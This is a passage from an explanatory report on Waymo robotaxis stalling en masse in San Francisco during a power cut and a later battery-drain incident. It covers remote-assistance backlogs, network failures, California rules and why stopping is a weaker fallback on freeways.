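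Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars, and the record mostly supports him. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the high share of cars that eventually drove on suggests that many of the requests for help were false alarms, meaning the car's own plan was sound. Waymo notes that nobody can be sure how often help was necessary without reviewing each stop. The rate of false alarms would have been harmless in a small outage, but this one was large enough for the requests to form a backlog.

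Waymo also had warning. Its cars had been detecting dark traffic signals for five hours before the backlog formed, so it had the data but was slow to act on it. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. He had to contact the company again in December, when, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* magazine investigation, he demanded that Waymo suspend the service, and it did.

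Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or return to base past the same dark signals. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the assistants treat every car as a separate case.

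Communications are another weak point, because a car without a connection cannot receive advice or live data. The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). California now requires companies to monitor the link through a redundant network and to describe what the car will do if the link fails, but an earthquake could cut the main and redundant networks at once. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

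Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having no power. Marking a region is a good remedy because one human decision replaces hundreds of identical requests. But it also raises the cars' confidence throughout the region, including at junctions where police officers are directing traffic and the four-way-stop rule does not apply.

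The remedy applies only to power cuts, and the next mass stoppage had a different cause. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in gridlock around the July holiday ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Waiting is usually the cautious choice, but it drains the battery, and a car with no charge can't follow an instruction to leave.

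### Why stopping is a weaker fallback on a freeway

When a vehicle cannot safely continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. In a city this usually means pulling over, or stopping in the lane if there is no space. The software must still judge where stopping is safe. The journalist's car in Atlanta first got stuck because it tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park.

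On a freeway, stopping in a lane can be more dangerous than the problem that prompted the stop. Suppose a driver approaching from behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 114 metres from 65 mph. If a lorry ahead changes lanes and reveals the stationary car only 60 metres away, a driver at 25 mph stops well short of it, but a driver at 65 mph hits it at about 57 mph unless there is space to swerve. Swerving is also dangerous, as the October 2025 crash around a stopped Waymo car on Highway 101 showed.

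California's rules require a company to describe how its car will respond if the driving system fails, either by moving a safe distance from the active lanes, "to the extent practicable", or by continuing until it can make a controlled stop. On a freeway, the next safe place to stop may be a mile away, so software that has just been found unreliable may have to keep driving for another minute or more. In a work zone, the hard shoulder may be closed or have people working on it.

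A car on a freeway also has less time to get help. If an assistant takes 30 seconds to understand the scene, a car at 25 mph travels about 340 metres in that time, and a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres, which is farther than its cameras and lidar can reliably see. If the freeway car asks for help when the first cones come into view, the answer will therefore usually come too late. Advance warning of closures is more valuable on freeways than on city streets because a car that learns of a closure before the last exit can leave the freeway at normal speed, without having to choose a place to stop.
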